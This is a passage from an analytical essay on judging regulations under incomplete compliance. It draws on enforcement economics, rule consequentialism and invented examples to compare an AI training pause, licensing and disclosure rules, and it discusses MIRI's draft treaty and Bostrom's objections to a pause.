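Large fines also have limits. Statutes often cap them, and Heyes quotes the economist Winston Harrington's warning that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair". A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, so some American corporations have put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. If every firm under the licence did the same, with $5 million in each subsidiary, a $30 million fine would deter no more than a $5 million one. The expected penalty would be $1.5 million and compliance would fall to 12.5%.

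The model so far assumes that a firm either complies or doesn't, but firms can break many rules by a little or a lot. The total fine then affects whether a firm breaks the rule, and how far it goes depends on how much the fine rises as the violation grows. A developer that faces a flat $10 million fine for exceeding a limit on the size of training runs pays the same for going 1% over as for going ten times over, so once it has decided to exceed it, the fine gives it no reason to stay near the limit.

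Firms can also change their odds of being punished. In one of Heyes's own models, they can spend money to make themselves harder to inspect, for instance by setting up spotless areas of a plant to occupy the inspectors. More frequent inspections make this concealment more worthwhile, so they may increase pollution, while more thorough inspections make it less worthwhile. Other economists in the survey let firms hire lawyers. In one of their models, a higher fine for illegal dumping may lead to more dumping because firms fight harder in court, whereas making legal disposal cheaper always reduces dumping. In the example, halving the costs of a licence, to a range from nothing to $6 million, would double compliance to 50% without changing the original fine. An analyst who thinks of enforcement only as inspections and fines could miss the option of making compliance cheaper.

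### Firms that comply when it doesn't seem to pay

Becker's model often predicts too little compliance. *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (Harrington, 1988) drew attention to this. American regulators inspected polluters rarely and seldom fined the ones they caught, yet most firms appeared to comply most of the time. Economists call this Harrington's paradox. If the disclosure rule had a 0.1 chance of detection and a $1 million fine, the expected penalty would be $100,000 and the formula would put compliance at 2.5%, but recorded compliance with actual regulations is rarely that low.

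Harrington's own explanation still assumes that firms are selfish, but inspectors now keep track of which firms they have caught. They move a firm they catch into a group that they visit more often and fine more heavily, and the firm can return to the lenient group by complying. The prospect of returning gives the firm a reason to comply beyond avoiding fines, and can induce it to comply at least some of the time even if complying costs more than the largest fine for a single violation. Firms may also obey for reasons outside the model, such as to protect their reputation with customers or because their managers think they ought to obey the law.

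Part of the paradox may come from inaccurate records. Heyes warns that regulators usually class a firm as compliant unless they have shown that it isn't. A 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's auditor, estimated that only 3% of the sources classed as fully compliant with air pollution limits really were.

The compliance rate also depends on the unit counted. A White House council estimated that 65% of industrial sources violated air pollution limits, but that they were in violation only 11% of the time, with excess emissions equal to 10% of the standards. Counting sources gives a compliance rate of 35%, and counting time gives 89%. Using the lower figure for one rule and the higher figure for another would create the same kind of mismatch as combining the NHS and CDC figures.

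Compliance is also harder to judge when a rule relies on firms' own reports. Heyes cites a finding that American state agencies required 84% of water polluters to report on themselves, compared with 28% of air polluters. Self-reporting can save inspectors work, because they don't have to catch firms that admit violations. But a firm then decides both what to do and what to report. In the disclosure example, 75% of firms might file their reports on time, but some of them might leave out the worst results. The filing rate would then overstate compliance.

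The formula therefore makes a poor stand-alone forecast, particularly for AI developers, whose compliance record is short and whose reputations may matter a lot to them. It works better for comparing two rules. If firms care about their reputations, the analyst can add the same reputational cost to the penalty for breaking either rule. Adding $1 million to the expected cost of breaking each rule in the example raises compliance with disclosure from 75% to 100%, and with the licence from 25% to about 33%. If breaking one rule would damage a firm's reputation more than breaking the other, the analyst can use different amounts and give evidence for the difference.

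### Who drops out

In Becker's model the violators are always the firms with the highest compliance costs, so OMB's warning against scaling total costs applies. If 100 firms are subject to the licence, full compliance would cost $600 million, and scaling that by the 25% compliance rate gives $150 million. That is four times the actual cost, because the 25 firms that comply are those with costs between zero and $3 million, and they pay $37.5 million in total.

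Estimates of the benefits can err in the other direction. If all 100 firms would do the same amount of harm, a licence that a quarter of them obey prevents a quarter of the harm, assuming it stops all harm from the firms that comply. In frontier AI, though, the firm with the most capable model may have the most to lose by waiting for permission, and its model may also be the most dangerous. If harm rises in proportion to the cost of compliance, the 25% of firms that obey the licence, which are those with the lowest costs, account for only about 6% of the potential harm. The 75% that obey the disclosure rule account for about 56%. Disclosure therefore covers nine times as much potential harm as the licence, although only three times as many firms comply with it. This still doesn't show that disclosure prevents more harm, because publishing a report may do less to stop a dangerous release than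 refusing permission does.

The calculation assumes that inspectors visit every firm equally often, but regulators may do better. Garvie and Keeler modelled a regulator with limited powers and resources that chooses its own monitoring strategy. In most circumstances, firms with higher abatement costs received a larger share of its attention and faced higher penalties. If inspectors under the licence could identify the firms with costs above $3 million and double those firms' chance of being caught to 0.6, all the firms with costs up to $6 million would comply, and the compliance rate would rise from 25% to 50%. Licensing officials might manage something like this if the firms with high compliance costs tend to have large data centres, which are hard to overlook. They would struggle if compliance costs depended on something private, such as how close a company was to overtaking a rival.

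### When enforcement reverses a ranking

In these examples, one rule costs much more to obey than the other. Research on pollution shows that enforcement can change the choice between two policies even when inspectors treat both the same way.

A government can reduce pollution by taxing each tonne or by issuing a limited number of tradable quotas. If it knows the costs and benefits, and everyone obeys, the two are equally good, because it can set the tax at the price the quotas would have sold for. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that they are no longer equally good when the costs are uncertain. With a tax, firms know what a tonne of pollution will cost them, but the government doesn't know how much they will cut. Quotas fix the amount of the cut but leave its cost uncertain.

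Weitzman found that the better choice depends on how quickly the cost of cutting another tonne rises as cuts get deeper (*C*) and how quickly the benefit of cutting another tonne falls (*B*). The tax is better if *C* is larger than *B*, because sticking to a fixed amount when cuts turn out to be expensive then does more damage than letting the amount vary.

Montero (2002), in *Prices versus quantities with incomplete enforcement*, repeated the comparison without assuming that everyone obeys. He explains the set-up in *Markets for Environmental Protection* (2004). Firms report their own emissions, and because inspections are expensive, the regulator checks only some of the firms that claim to have cut pollution. A firm caught in a false report pays a fine and has to comply in the next period. If the chance of inspection is φ, then at any time a share γ = φ / (1 + φ) of the firms with an incentive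 to cheat are complying because an inspector caught them in the previous period.

Montero found that under weak enforcement, taxes and quotas are still equally good when costs and benefits are known. When they are uncertain, weak enforcement improves the case for quotas because it lets them adjust to high costs. A fully obeyed quota forces the same cut however expensive it turns out to be, but under weak enforcement more firms cheat when costs are high, so both the cut and its cost come out lower than planned.

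In the version with straight-line cost and benefit curves, the tax is now better than quotas only if *C* is larger than (2 − γ) × *B*. Suppose *C* is 10 and *B* is 8. The tax is better under Weitzman's test, because *C* is larger than *B*. But if the chance of inspection is one in four, γ is 0.2 and (2 − γ) × *B* is 14.4, so quotas are better. An analyst who assumed full compliance with both policies would have treated them equally but wrongly chosen the tax.

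The reversal happens only in a limited range. Since 2 − γ is always below 2, the tax still performs better whenever *B* is less than half of *C*. *Prices vs. quantities with incomplete enforcement* (Montero, 1999), an earlier draft, said in its abstract that a quantity instrument performs "better" under uncertainty. The published abstract says "relatively better", which fits the formula.

Montero gave both policies the same kind of enforcement. Rohling (2010), in *Prices vs. Quantities with incomplete enforcement and different enforcement probabilities*, let enforcement differ, arguing that countries would find an international carbon tax harder to enforce than an international quota. The choice then depends on the size of the benefits of cutting pollution and on features of the institutions involved, as well as on the slopes. Rohling's simulations suggest that quotas might be the better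 climate policy after all. But the simulations assume that enforcement is stricter for quotas, so they aren't evidence that it would be. Likewise, a comparison that assumes governments would police an AI licence more strictly than a disclosure law isn't evidence that they would.

Other studies find further ways that enforcement matters, but they don't agree on which policy is better. *Taxes, Permits, and the Adoption of Abatement Technology under Imperfect Compliance* (Villegas and Coria, 2009) adds a new technology that firms can adopt. Taxes may then lead to less damage from emissions, while permits lower the costs of abatement, investment and enforcement, and the overall ranking depends on which effect is larger. *Prices versus Quantities* (Hansen, Jensen and Russell, 2006) compares landing fees with fishing quotas and suggests that noncompliance may be a more important source of uncertainty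 than the biology and economics that earlier studies focused on.

Analysts can also be too quick to expect disobedience. Stranlund, Chavez and Villena (2009) object that most theoretical work on pollution taxes assumes full compliance is unattainable. In their model, collecting a tax costs the government nothing, but collecting penalties from evaders is expensive. If the expected penalty for each unit of evasion is constant, the most cost-effective policy enforces the tax strictly enough that every firm pays.

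Full compliance can therefore be a forecast as well as an ideal. In the licence example, it would take an expected penalty of $12 million, which is equivalent to a $40 million fine with a 30% chance of detection. An analyst who can show that the legislature would pass such a fine, that firms could pay it and that inspectors would catch 30% of violators has good grounds for expecting full compliance.

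## The view that rules should be judged over a range of compliance

An analyst who judges rules at either full or expected compliance gets a single number for each rule, which doesn't show how the rule's value changes with compliance. A rule worth 60 units at 80% compliance might be worth 58 at 70%, or it might be worth nothing, and anyone unsure of the compliance rate would want to know which.

A compliance profile addresses this by covering every possible compliance rate. Moral philosophy has a similar idea. Smith, in *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (2010), drew "acceptance profiles" of rival moral codes, which show how much good each code would do if a quarter, half or all of a society accepted it. Philosophers disagree about which part of such a graph to use when choosing between two codes, and an analyst can apply their answers to laws with small changes.

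### Four options at five rates

The table gives profiles for the four AI options. Its numbers are invented and are not evidence about any real pause, licence or disclosure law.

| Compliance rate | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause | −5 | −10 | 0 | 30 | 100 |
| Licensing | −5 | 5 | 25 | 55 | 70 |
| Disclosure | 0 | 15 | 22 | 30 | 35 |
| No new rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

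The figures are net benefits compared with the baseline of no new rule, so that option scores zero at every level of compliance. The baseline already accounts for companies that break existing laws and their own promises. At 0% compliance, the pause and the licence each score −5 because the government runs an office to administer them although no one complies. The pause scores even lower at 25%, assuming that the few developers who stop lose ground to the rest, and it gains most of its value between 75% and 100% compliance. Disclosure gains value at lower levels because even half the reports are worth reading. Whether real profiles look like this depends on what happens when some developers comply and others do not.

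### Accepting a rule and obeying it

The philosophers' debate is about rule consequentialism, the theory that an act is wrong if the code of rules with the best consequences forbids it. Defenders of the theory have to say how many people they assume would accept the code.

Accepting a code is not quite the same as complying with it. In the sense that Smith takes from the philosopher Brad Hooker, people who accept a rule are disposed to follow it, feel guilty when they break it and resent others who do, but they may still break it when tempted. Other people comply with rules they don't accept because, as Miller (2020) notes in *From Compliance, to Acceptance, to Teaching*, enforcement can make them. Acceptance may also do some good apart from its effect on behavior, since the mere thought of a set of rules can reassure people.

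For AI laws, the difference matters mainly because it affects the cost of securing compliance. If developers think a licence is reasonable, a few inspectors might secure a compliance rate that would otherwise require many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) makes a similar point about moral codes. In its example, a demanding code is worth 5 units more than a simple one once people accept it, but teaching it uses up 7 units instead of 1, so the simple code comes out ahead by 1. A compliance profile should likewise subtract the cost of reaching each rate.

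### Choosing a single rate

Teemu Toppinen argued in 2016 for judging codes at 100% acceptance. The pause ranks first in the table at that level, with 100. The usual objection is that the best code for a world without wrongdoers would leave out rules for dealing with them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, rules about punishment take effort to teach and would do little or no good in a world where everyone behaved. Perl, in *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism*, reports a related objection from Derek Parfit, that this version of the theory makes pacifism a duty, because nobody would need violence in self-defence if everybody accepted a rule against ever using it.

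According to Miller, Toppinen answers that the theory can be defended if it counts "robustly demanding goods" among the things worth having. Friendship is the standard example, because being someone's friend depends partly on how you would treat them if circumstances were different. A code might then be worse for lacking a rule about wrongdoers, even where there are none. This doesn't help much with regulation, because a licensing office needs no inspectors at full compliance, and the licence that looks cheapest under that assumption is one that nobody could enforce.

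Hooker sets the rate at 90%. *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism* (Hooker and Fletcher 2008) defends this figure as a compromise. The rate should be close enough to 100% to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everybody, but far enough below it that the code has to deal with people who reject the rules.

Michael Ridge objected that the choice of 90% is arbitrary, and the table shows that this choice could determine which rule scores higher. If the values follow straight lines between the columns, the pause is worth 72 and licensing 64 at 90% compliance, but at 85% licensing is ahead by 61 to 58. The lines cross at about 86%, so an analyst who picked 90% because it sounded reasonable would favor the pause only because of that pick.

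Hooker and Fletcher think the objection has very little force as long as the resulting rules have no implausible implications. This may be a fair reply for moral codes, because most people are sure that a good code forbids murder and can check the theory against that conviction. People share no comparable conviction about AI licensing to check a result against.

Ridge also worried that a code chosen for 90% acceptance would give bad advice where far fewer people accept it. Preaching morality to the neighbours would be arrogant in a society where 90% already accept the right rules, but it might be a duty where only 60% do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the code would already include general duties to help others and prevent disasters, which would require preaching wherever it did enough good. A law can contain similar fallbacks. For example, a pause that lapsed if fewer than half of developers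 complied would avoid some of the losses that occur when compliance is low.

Applying a common compliance rate has the same flaw here as it had for the contraceptives, because some options are harder to obey than others. At a common rate of 75%, licensing would come first with 55, and the pause and disclosure would tie at 30.

### Averages and best cases

Ridge proposed averaging a code's value over every level of acceptance from 0 to 100%, to avoid picking a single rate. Licensing is the best rule in the table by this method, with a plain average of 30, followed by the pause at 23, disclosure at 20.4 and no new rule at 0.

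Hooker and Fletcher show how one extreme value can distort this method's result. In their example, code A is worth 100 at each of three acceptance rates. Code B is worth −10 at two of them and 323 at full acceptance, so its average is 101. Ridge's method selects code B, although it is far worse at two of the three rates and full acceptance may be impossible. The same would happen in the table if the pause were worth 140 at full compliance instead of 100. Its average would rise to 31 and overtake licensing's, although nothing would have changed at the rates a regulator was likely to achieve. Hooker and Fletcher also object that comparing three codes at every whole percentage would take 303 calculations. This is a bigger problem for a person deciding whether to keep a promise than for a ministry that can use a spreadsheet.

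Smith thinks testing a code at every rate of acceptance is pointless because people will in fact accept it at only one. She imagines a generation deciding which code to teach its children. They can influence how many children accept a code, for instance by teaching it more harshly, but the burden of winning over the last few people may outweigh the benefit. They should therefore find the rate at which each code does the most good, choose the code that does the most good at its best rate, and teach it only as hard as needed to reach that rate.

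Every new rule in the table is worth most at 100% compliance, so the pause also comes out best under this method. A rule's value can easily peak at a lower level. If bringing the last quarter of developers under the licence took another 20 units' worth of inspectors, licensing would be worth 50 at full compliance and 55 at 75%, and a sensible regulator would stop at 75%.

The trouble with choosing by the highest peak is that a society may have little chance of reaching it. Tobia, in *Rule Consequentialism and the Problem of Partial Acceptance* (2013), makes this objection and also criticises Ridge's average for treating every rate as equally likely. He proposes weighting each value by the probability of the rate that produces it. If *p*(*r*) is the probability of compliance rate *r* and *V*(*r*) is the rule's value at that rate, the rule's score is

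Σ *p*(*r*) × *V*(*r*),

summed over all the rates.

Weighting a rule's value at each compliance rate by the probability of that rate can give a different score from taking its value at the average rate. Suppose compliance with a pause is all or nothing, with an even chance that every developer stops or none does. The average rate is 50%, where the pause is worth 0, but the pause would be worth either 100 or −5, so its weighted score is 47.5. An analyst who used the average rate would rank the pause below fully obeyed disclosure, when the pause should rank above it.

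Tobia concedes that his method may choose a code with a small chance of an enormous benefit over one that is good at every rate of compliance. He thinks this is acceptable because the enormous benefit counts only in proportion to its probability. The method would be hard to apply to a pause that no government has tried, because the probabilities would be largely guesswork and a reader could think the resulting score is more precise than it is.

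### Designing for knaves

An analyst who has no usable probabilities for the levels of compliance can compare the rules by their worst outcomes. Tobia, in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* (2018), lists this as an option that nobody had yet defended in the debate over moral codes. In the table, the worst outcome is a loss of 10 units for the pause and 5 for licensing. Disclosure never falls below zero, so it ties for first with having no new rule.

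This approach has a long history in constitutional thought. In 1741 David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a system of government should suppose every man to be a knave who pursues only his private interest. Like Brennan and Buchanan, he meant this as a precaution. The case for it is that checks on honest people usually do much less harm than a lack of checks on dishonest ones.

Pennington (2017), in *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets*, argues that an institution should be judged on how it copes with two permanent facts about people. They are ignorant, often without knowing what they are missing, and some of them will exploit any opportunity. Like Demsetz, he wants analysts to hold rival economic systems to the same assumptions, which he calls "analytical symmetry", but he puts more weight on whether a system lets people notice and correct their mistakes.

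Pennington sees little value in comparisons under ideal conditions. He argues that with perfect information, free markets and central planning would be equally efficient, and that with full compliance, any type of regime could achieve justice. That may be true of whole systems that people could steer towards the same goal. The argument is less convincing for particular rules, because a pause and a disclosure law would require different things of developers even if both were perfectly obeyed.

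Pennington concludes that markets should have priority, largely because people can leave arrangements that serve them badly. That reason applies to an AI company's customers but not to people harmed by a model they never chose to use. An analyst can therefore use Pennington's test without accepting his conclusion.

However, judging rules only by their worst results gives up too much. In the table, it ranks disclosure no higher than doing nothing, although disclosure does better at every compliance rate above zero. It also rules out licensing, which has a possible loss of 5 but a possible gain of 70, a risk that even a cautious person might accept.

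A cautious analyst could also compare the rules by their greatest possible regret, which is the most each could fall short of the best option when all the rules get the same compliance rate. That is 65 units for disclosure, 30 for licensing and 25 for the pause. An analyst who wanted to minimize this regret would choose the pause, which scores worst under the worst-case method.

Hume's maxim still holds despite this objection if designers assign a probability to encountering knaves. Suppose inspectors cost 5 units and would stop a dishonest developer from causing 50 units of harm. They are worth hiring if the chance of such a developer is above 10%, but at 2% they would cost five times the harm they prevent on average.

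### Working out the rate

Miller's *Solving Rule-Consequentialism's Acceptance Rate Problem* (2015) proposed that philosophers calculate an acceptance rate instead of assuming one. They would evaluate each code together with a stated method of teaching and enforcing it, then work out how many people would accept and obey each of its rules. Nearly everyone might accept a rule against murder, while far fewer would accept a rule about giving to charity. Economists do something similar with Becker's formula.

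Tobia objects that a method of enforcement doesn't guarantee any particular rate of compliance, so the analyst must still decide whether to use the average result, the best one or something else. Governments may also fail to carry out the method they choose. One of his examples has four codes and four methods, and the best pairing is worth 10. But if the method in that pairing has only a one in ten chance of being carried out, the pairing's code is worth 2.8 on average, while another code is worth 6.4. A legislature that plans for a strong inspectorate and gets a weak one would have much the same problem.

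In his later paper, Miller replied that the argument over how to choose under uncertainty has distracted philosophers from the question of what to make assumptions about. This seems right for legislation, since a legislature can set the size of a fine by law but not the compliance rate. If so, Tobia's objection is a reason to give the calculated compliance rate a margin of error.

Suppose such a calculation leads an analyst to expect 50% compliance with both the pause and licensing, and 75% with disclosure. Disclosure then comes first with 30, leaving aside for now the uncertainty around those rates. The next table compares this result with the others.

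| How the analyst judges | Pause | Licensing | Disclosure | No new rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full compliance, or each rule's best rate | 100 | 70 | 35 | 0 |
| 90% for every rule | 72 | 64 | 33 | 0 |
| 75% for every rule | 30 | 55 | 30 | 0 |
| Plain average | 23 | 30 | 20.4 | 0 |
| Worst case | −10 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected rates of 50, 50 and 75% | 0 | 25 | 30 | 0 |

Each new rule ranks first in at least one row, although the profiles are the same throughout. Two analysts could agree on everything in the original table and still recommend different laws, without either making a mixed comparison.

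### The break-even test

People who cannot agree on a compliance rate may still agree on whether it is above or below some threshold. The break-even test finds that threshold by comparing a rule with its strongest rival at the rival's expected compliance. For the pause, that rival is disclosure, worth 30. The pause's profile reaches 30 at 75% compliance, so the pause beats disclosure only if its compliance is above 75%.

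The analyst then doesn't need to know whether compliance with the pause would be 45% or 65%, because disclosure does better in both cases. Advocates of the pause have to give reasons to expect compliance above 75%, and opponents have to show why it would fall short. The EPA's advice to discuss how sensitive results are to the compliance rate serves a similar purpose.

Licensing breaks even with disclosure at a rate of about 54%, so it is 4 points short of overtaking disclosure, while the pause is 25 points short. The ranking of 30, 25 and 0 does not show these margins. If the expected rates could be wrong by 10 points either way, the analyst should treat licensing and disclosure as roughly level but can still place the pause behind disclosure.

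The threshold also depends on compliance with the disclosure law, so the analyst should vary that too. If half of developers obeyed the law, it would be worth 22, and the pause would need about 68% compliance to beat it. If all of them obeyed, the pause would need about 77%. Because the threshold changes little over this range, the exact rate of compliance with disclosure is not worth arguing about.

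A mixed comparison can occur here too. The pause needs about 71% compliance to match licensing at its expected 50%. An opponent of the pause who assumed full compliance with licensing would raise the required figure to about 89%.

The test can also show how much enforcement is worth. If extra inspectors would raise compliance with the pause from 50% to 90%, the pause would be worth 72 units before subtracting the inspectors' cost, or 42 more than disclosure. A government that had ruled out the pause as unenforceable should reconsider it if the inspectors would cost less than 42 units.

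### Three factories on a river

So far, every rule has had one value at each compliance rate. Smith thinks this assumption fails for rules that tell people to respond to what others do. In her example, three factories stand on a river. The river stays healthy if no more than one of them discharges its waste, and burning waste instead is safe but expensive. The sensible code tells each owner:

- If both of the others are discharging, discharge too, because the river is already lost.
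- If exactly one of the others is discharging, burn your waste.
- If neither of the others is discharging, discharge yours and save the money.

If all three owners discharge, each has two neighbours who are discharging, so each is obeying the code, and the river is polluted. If two owners burn their waste and one discharges, all three are still obeying the code, but the river is healthy. Full compliance can produce either result, so the code has no single value at 100% compliance. The same problem arises at lower rates wherever all three owners on a river accept the code.

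Smith raises the further difficulty that a code's results depend on how the people who reject it behave. If 60% of a society accepts a duty to repay debts, the other 40% might pay late, not pay at all or murder their creditors. In her example of two codes at 50% acceptance, the first scores 175 to the second's 160 if those who reject the code follow their own interests, but 70 to the second's 80 if they follow conventional morality. She considers both difficulties fatal to rule consequentialism unless somebody finds a solution.

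Yeo replies in a 2017 paper with the same title, *Measuring the Consequences of Rules*, that this is ordinary uncertainty and that expected values can deal with it. If a healthy river is worth 100 and a polluted one is worth 0, and the two are equally likely, universal acceptance of the code has an expected value of 50.

The even chance needs defending, because exactly one factory can discharge in three ways, while all three can discharge in only one. Treating those four patterns as equally likely would make the code worth 75. Yeo suggests settling such questions with experiments in which people follow the code, and assuming the worst case if no evidence exists. He also thinks Smith's argument would rule out evaluating too many rules. For example, a law requiring at least one parent to take ten days of leave leaves open which parent will take them, but few philosophers would conclude that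 it can't be evaluated.

Yeo's reply is good enough for policy if analysts say what they expect violators to do. The effect of a pause with 75% compliance depends on whether the remaining developers slightly exceed the limit or train the largest models they can.

The river case also affects how analysts should treat a conditional pause, under which each developer agrees to stop if all the others do. Everyone complies if all the developers stop, but everyone also complies if none of them does, because nobody's condition has been met. Suppose the agreement is worth 100 units in the first case and −5 in the second, as in the pause's row of the table. Its expected value would be higher than disclosure's 30 if the chance of all the developers stopping were above one in three. A forecast of the compliance rate would not help analysts estimate that chance, since the rate is 100% in both cases.

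## The arguments over an AI pause, compared on equal terms

Whether developers stop under a conditional pause depends on its terms and who else has agreed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, has published detailed terms in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Scher and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a worldwide halt on work towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They argue that nobody knows how to make such a system safe, and that governments should not accept even a 10% chance of human extinction. The halt would last until researchers had solved the problem, which could take decades.

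### The draft treaty

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took. Developers would need approval from an international agency for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, and could do smaller ones freely. People could go on using existing models. Governments would have 120 days to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a site that inspectors can visit.

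The draft also bans research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for four years, a training run at the legal limit would match one that uses 81 times as much computation today.

The United States and China have to join, because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow because their leaders come to understand the danger, want access to computing, or fear sanctions. Members would sell no AI chips or chip-making equipment to states that stay outside. If members have credible evidence that any state is trying to build superintelligence, they may, as a last resort, sabotage its computers or destroy them by military force. A member can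 leave after a year's notice, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters, and the others may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence.

These terms apply to outsiders almost as if they had joined. The members' own duties are looser. They may act against a rogue project but don't have to, and they are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help look for dangerous work in other countries. Every member could therefore fully obey the treaty while an outsider built superintelligence. As with the code for the three factories, full compliance with the draft could lead to different results.

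The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the proposal, wants at least as much adherence as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has. That treaty has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The team says that one reckless AI project outside the agreement could cancel out everyone else's caution. By that standard, an AI treaty with the same record would have failed, even though the record might be respectable for nuclear weapons.

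The team answers that outsiders would not have the chips. A handful of companies in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea control most of the difficult steps in chipmaking. That is a good reason to expect outsiders to be slow, though the lack of chips would hold them back less if their researchers found ways to train models with less computation.

### Adopting, joining and obeying

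People arguing about an AI pause treaty often fail to distinguish whether governments will adopt it, which of them will join, and whether the members will obey it. An earlier pause in nuclear testing shows how these questions differ. A speaker in the Senate debate recorded in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* said that the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing after exchanging statements of intention, without adopting a formal agreement. France had made no commitment and began testing in 1960. The Soviet government warned that French tests might lead it to resume testing, and it did so on 1 September 1961, after long preparations.

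France had not joined, so its tests broke no commitment. But they gave the Soviet Union, which had joined at least informally, a reason, or an excuse, to stop complying and resume its own tests. An analyst who estimates compliance among the members of an AI pause should therefore consider what outsiders will be doing during the pause.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. This is a reason to doubt that a campaign for a pause will succeed, but it doesn't show that a pause would be bad. Suppose an adopted pause would do 40 units of good, assuming realistic participation and compliance, and a failed campaign would do 2 units of harm. Campaigning is then worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 5%. If an adopted pause would do harm, campaigning for it would be a mistake whatever its chance of success.

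The chance of adoption also affects how much obedience to expect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a government's leaders become convinced that superintelligence would kill them. Convinced leaders would adopt a pause half the time and obey it 90% of the time. Unconvinced leaders would adopt one 5% of the time, perhaps to please voters, and obey it 30% of the time. Across all governments, the average chance of obedience is 42%. But about 71% of the governments that adopt the pause have convinced leaders, so the chance of obedience among adopters is 73%.

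Opponents who point to today's indifferent governments are therefore predicting the behaviour of governments that mostly wouldn't have signed a pause treaty. Their prediction becomes more reasonable once people with other views replace the leaders who signed it.

Sceptics also ask what a treaty would say. Some advocates consider this question premature because, in their view, states with a clear common aim work out the terms as they negotiate and close loopholes as people find them, as the nuclear powers did over several decades. That is a good answer to anyone who says talks cannot begin without a finished text. But these advocates assume that members would cooperate in closing loopholes, while they take the race as it is. An analyst cannot check that assumption without knowing the treaty's terms, because compliance depends on provisions such as penalties and inspections.

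### A company, a country or the world

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) distinguishes three kinds of pause: a leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions, a government imposes a moratorium, or there is an international ban. The time each could gain depends on how soon somebody else catches up. The first row below follows Bostrom's description of current leads, and the other rows use estimates by Scher and colleagues.

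| Who stops | Time gained | What has to go right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One leading company | A few months | The company keeps to its own decision |
| The United States | About six months | Every American developer obeys |
| The United States and China | A couple of years | Both governments obey and control their developers |
| Nearly every state | Possibly decades | Members obey and outsiders can't catch up |

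These estimates of the time gained assume that everyone in the group stops and nobody outside it slows down. An American pause would gain less than six months if one American developer carried on in secret, and more if a Chinese company decided to be careful too. Scher and colleagues also say that nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence, so it is unclear how much of the danger a six-month delay would affect.

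Bostrom finds the one-company pause relatively attractive. It needs no enforcement, and it can't become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. For the same reason, it achieves little when several companies are about equally advanced. A government moratorium can last longer, but Bostrom thinks it is more likely to drag on or to push AI work into the military.

A country can pause on the condition that others do too. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on a speech of June 1963 records President John F. Kennedy's pledge that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Such a pledge limits the harm if others cheat, provided the government can tell when they have resumed. That is harder to do for a training run in a data centre than for a nuclear test in the atmosphere.

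### Fourteen ways to backfire

Bostrom is not against every pause. He favours moving quickly until developers are able to build superintelligence, then possibly pausing for a short time before they deploy it. But he lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. They depend on quite different assumptions about compliance:

| When the harm could occur | Bostrom's examples |
| --- | --- |
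| Even if no government adopts a pause | Warnings lose credibility when no disaster follows; states compete harder; some campaigners turn violent; AI companies close ranks against safety researchers |
| If the rule is badly designed or leaves something out | Paperwork replaces safety work; military projects continue under an exemption; chips and methods keep improving, so AI leaps ahead when the pause ends |
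| If some states stay out or cheat | Work moves to less careful developers or goes underground; members cheat or accuse each other of cheating |
| Even if everyone joins and obeys | The pause comes too early; it causes a recession; existing dangers last longer; the enforcement system becomes oppressive; the pause becomes permanent |

Some advocates reply that much of this list describes failed pauses, and that a real pause would not leak. This reply addresses at most the five examples in the middle two rows. It also assumes full compliance, because it counts only successful pauses as pauses.

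Bostrom presents a global ban as a choice between two dangers. If states enforce it tightly, AI development can't continue in any country, so the ban could become permanent or lead towards a worldwide tyranny. If they enforce it loosely, development continues in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes. A critic can't count both dangers at full strength against the same ban, because enforcement tight enough to stop development in every country would also make secret programmes difficult.

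Advocates can make the reverse mistake. Scher and colleagues want checks on researchers to be "non-invasive" and want states to be confident that nobody is hiding a project, but it may not be possible to have much of both.

Opponents made similar arguments in 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. They expected a realistic pause to cover only some Western countries and push research to places with weaker rules. They also thought it would slow safety research, because researchers learn by testing their ideas on advanced models. This second argument applies even if everyone obeys the pause, but it has weakened because today's models are far more capable than GPT-4 and would give researchers much more to study. It still holds for any problem that appears only in models stronger than today's.

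They also argued that developers could make a sudden leap when a pause ended, because chips would have kept improving. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it will be 16 times as great after a ten-year pause. The argument assumes full obedience to a ban that doesn't cover chip research. MIRI's draft treaty does cover it, so opponents of that draft would have to argue that states would break this part.

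Bostrom's main objection to a long delay applies even if everyone complies. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing. He weighs the deaths during a wait against the progress safety researchers could make in the same time. In his basic model, people can expect to live another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching now would carry a 30% risk of killing everyone, and safety research reduces this risk by a tenth each year, his formula gives a best wait of about four and a half years. If the risk falls by only a twentieth each year, the formula favours launching immediately.

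In this model, no developer goes ahead while the others wait. In practice, some might ignore a pause, and work could move to developers who do less for safety. The risk would then fall more slowly, and the pause might not be worthwhile even if one that everyone obeyed would have been.

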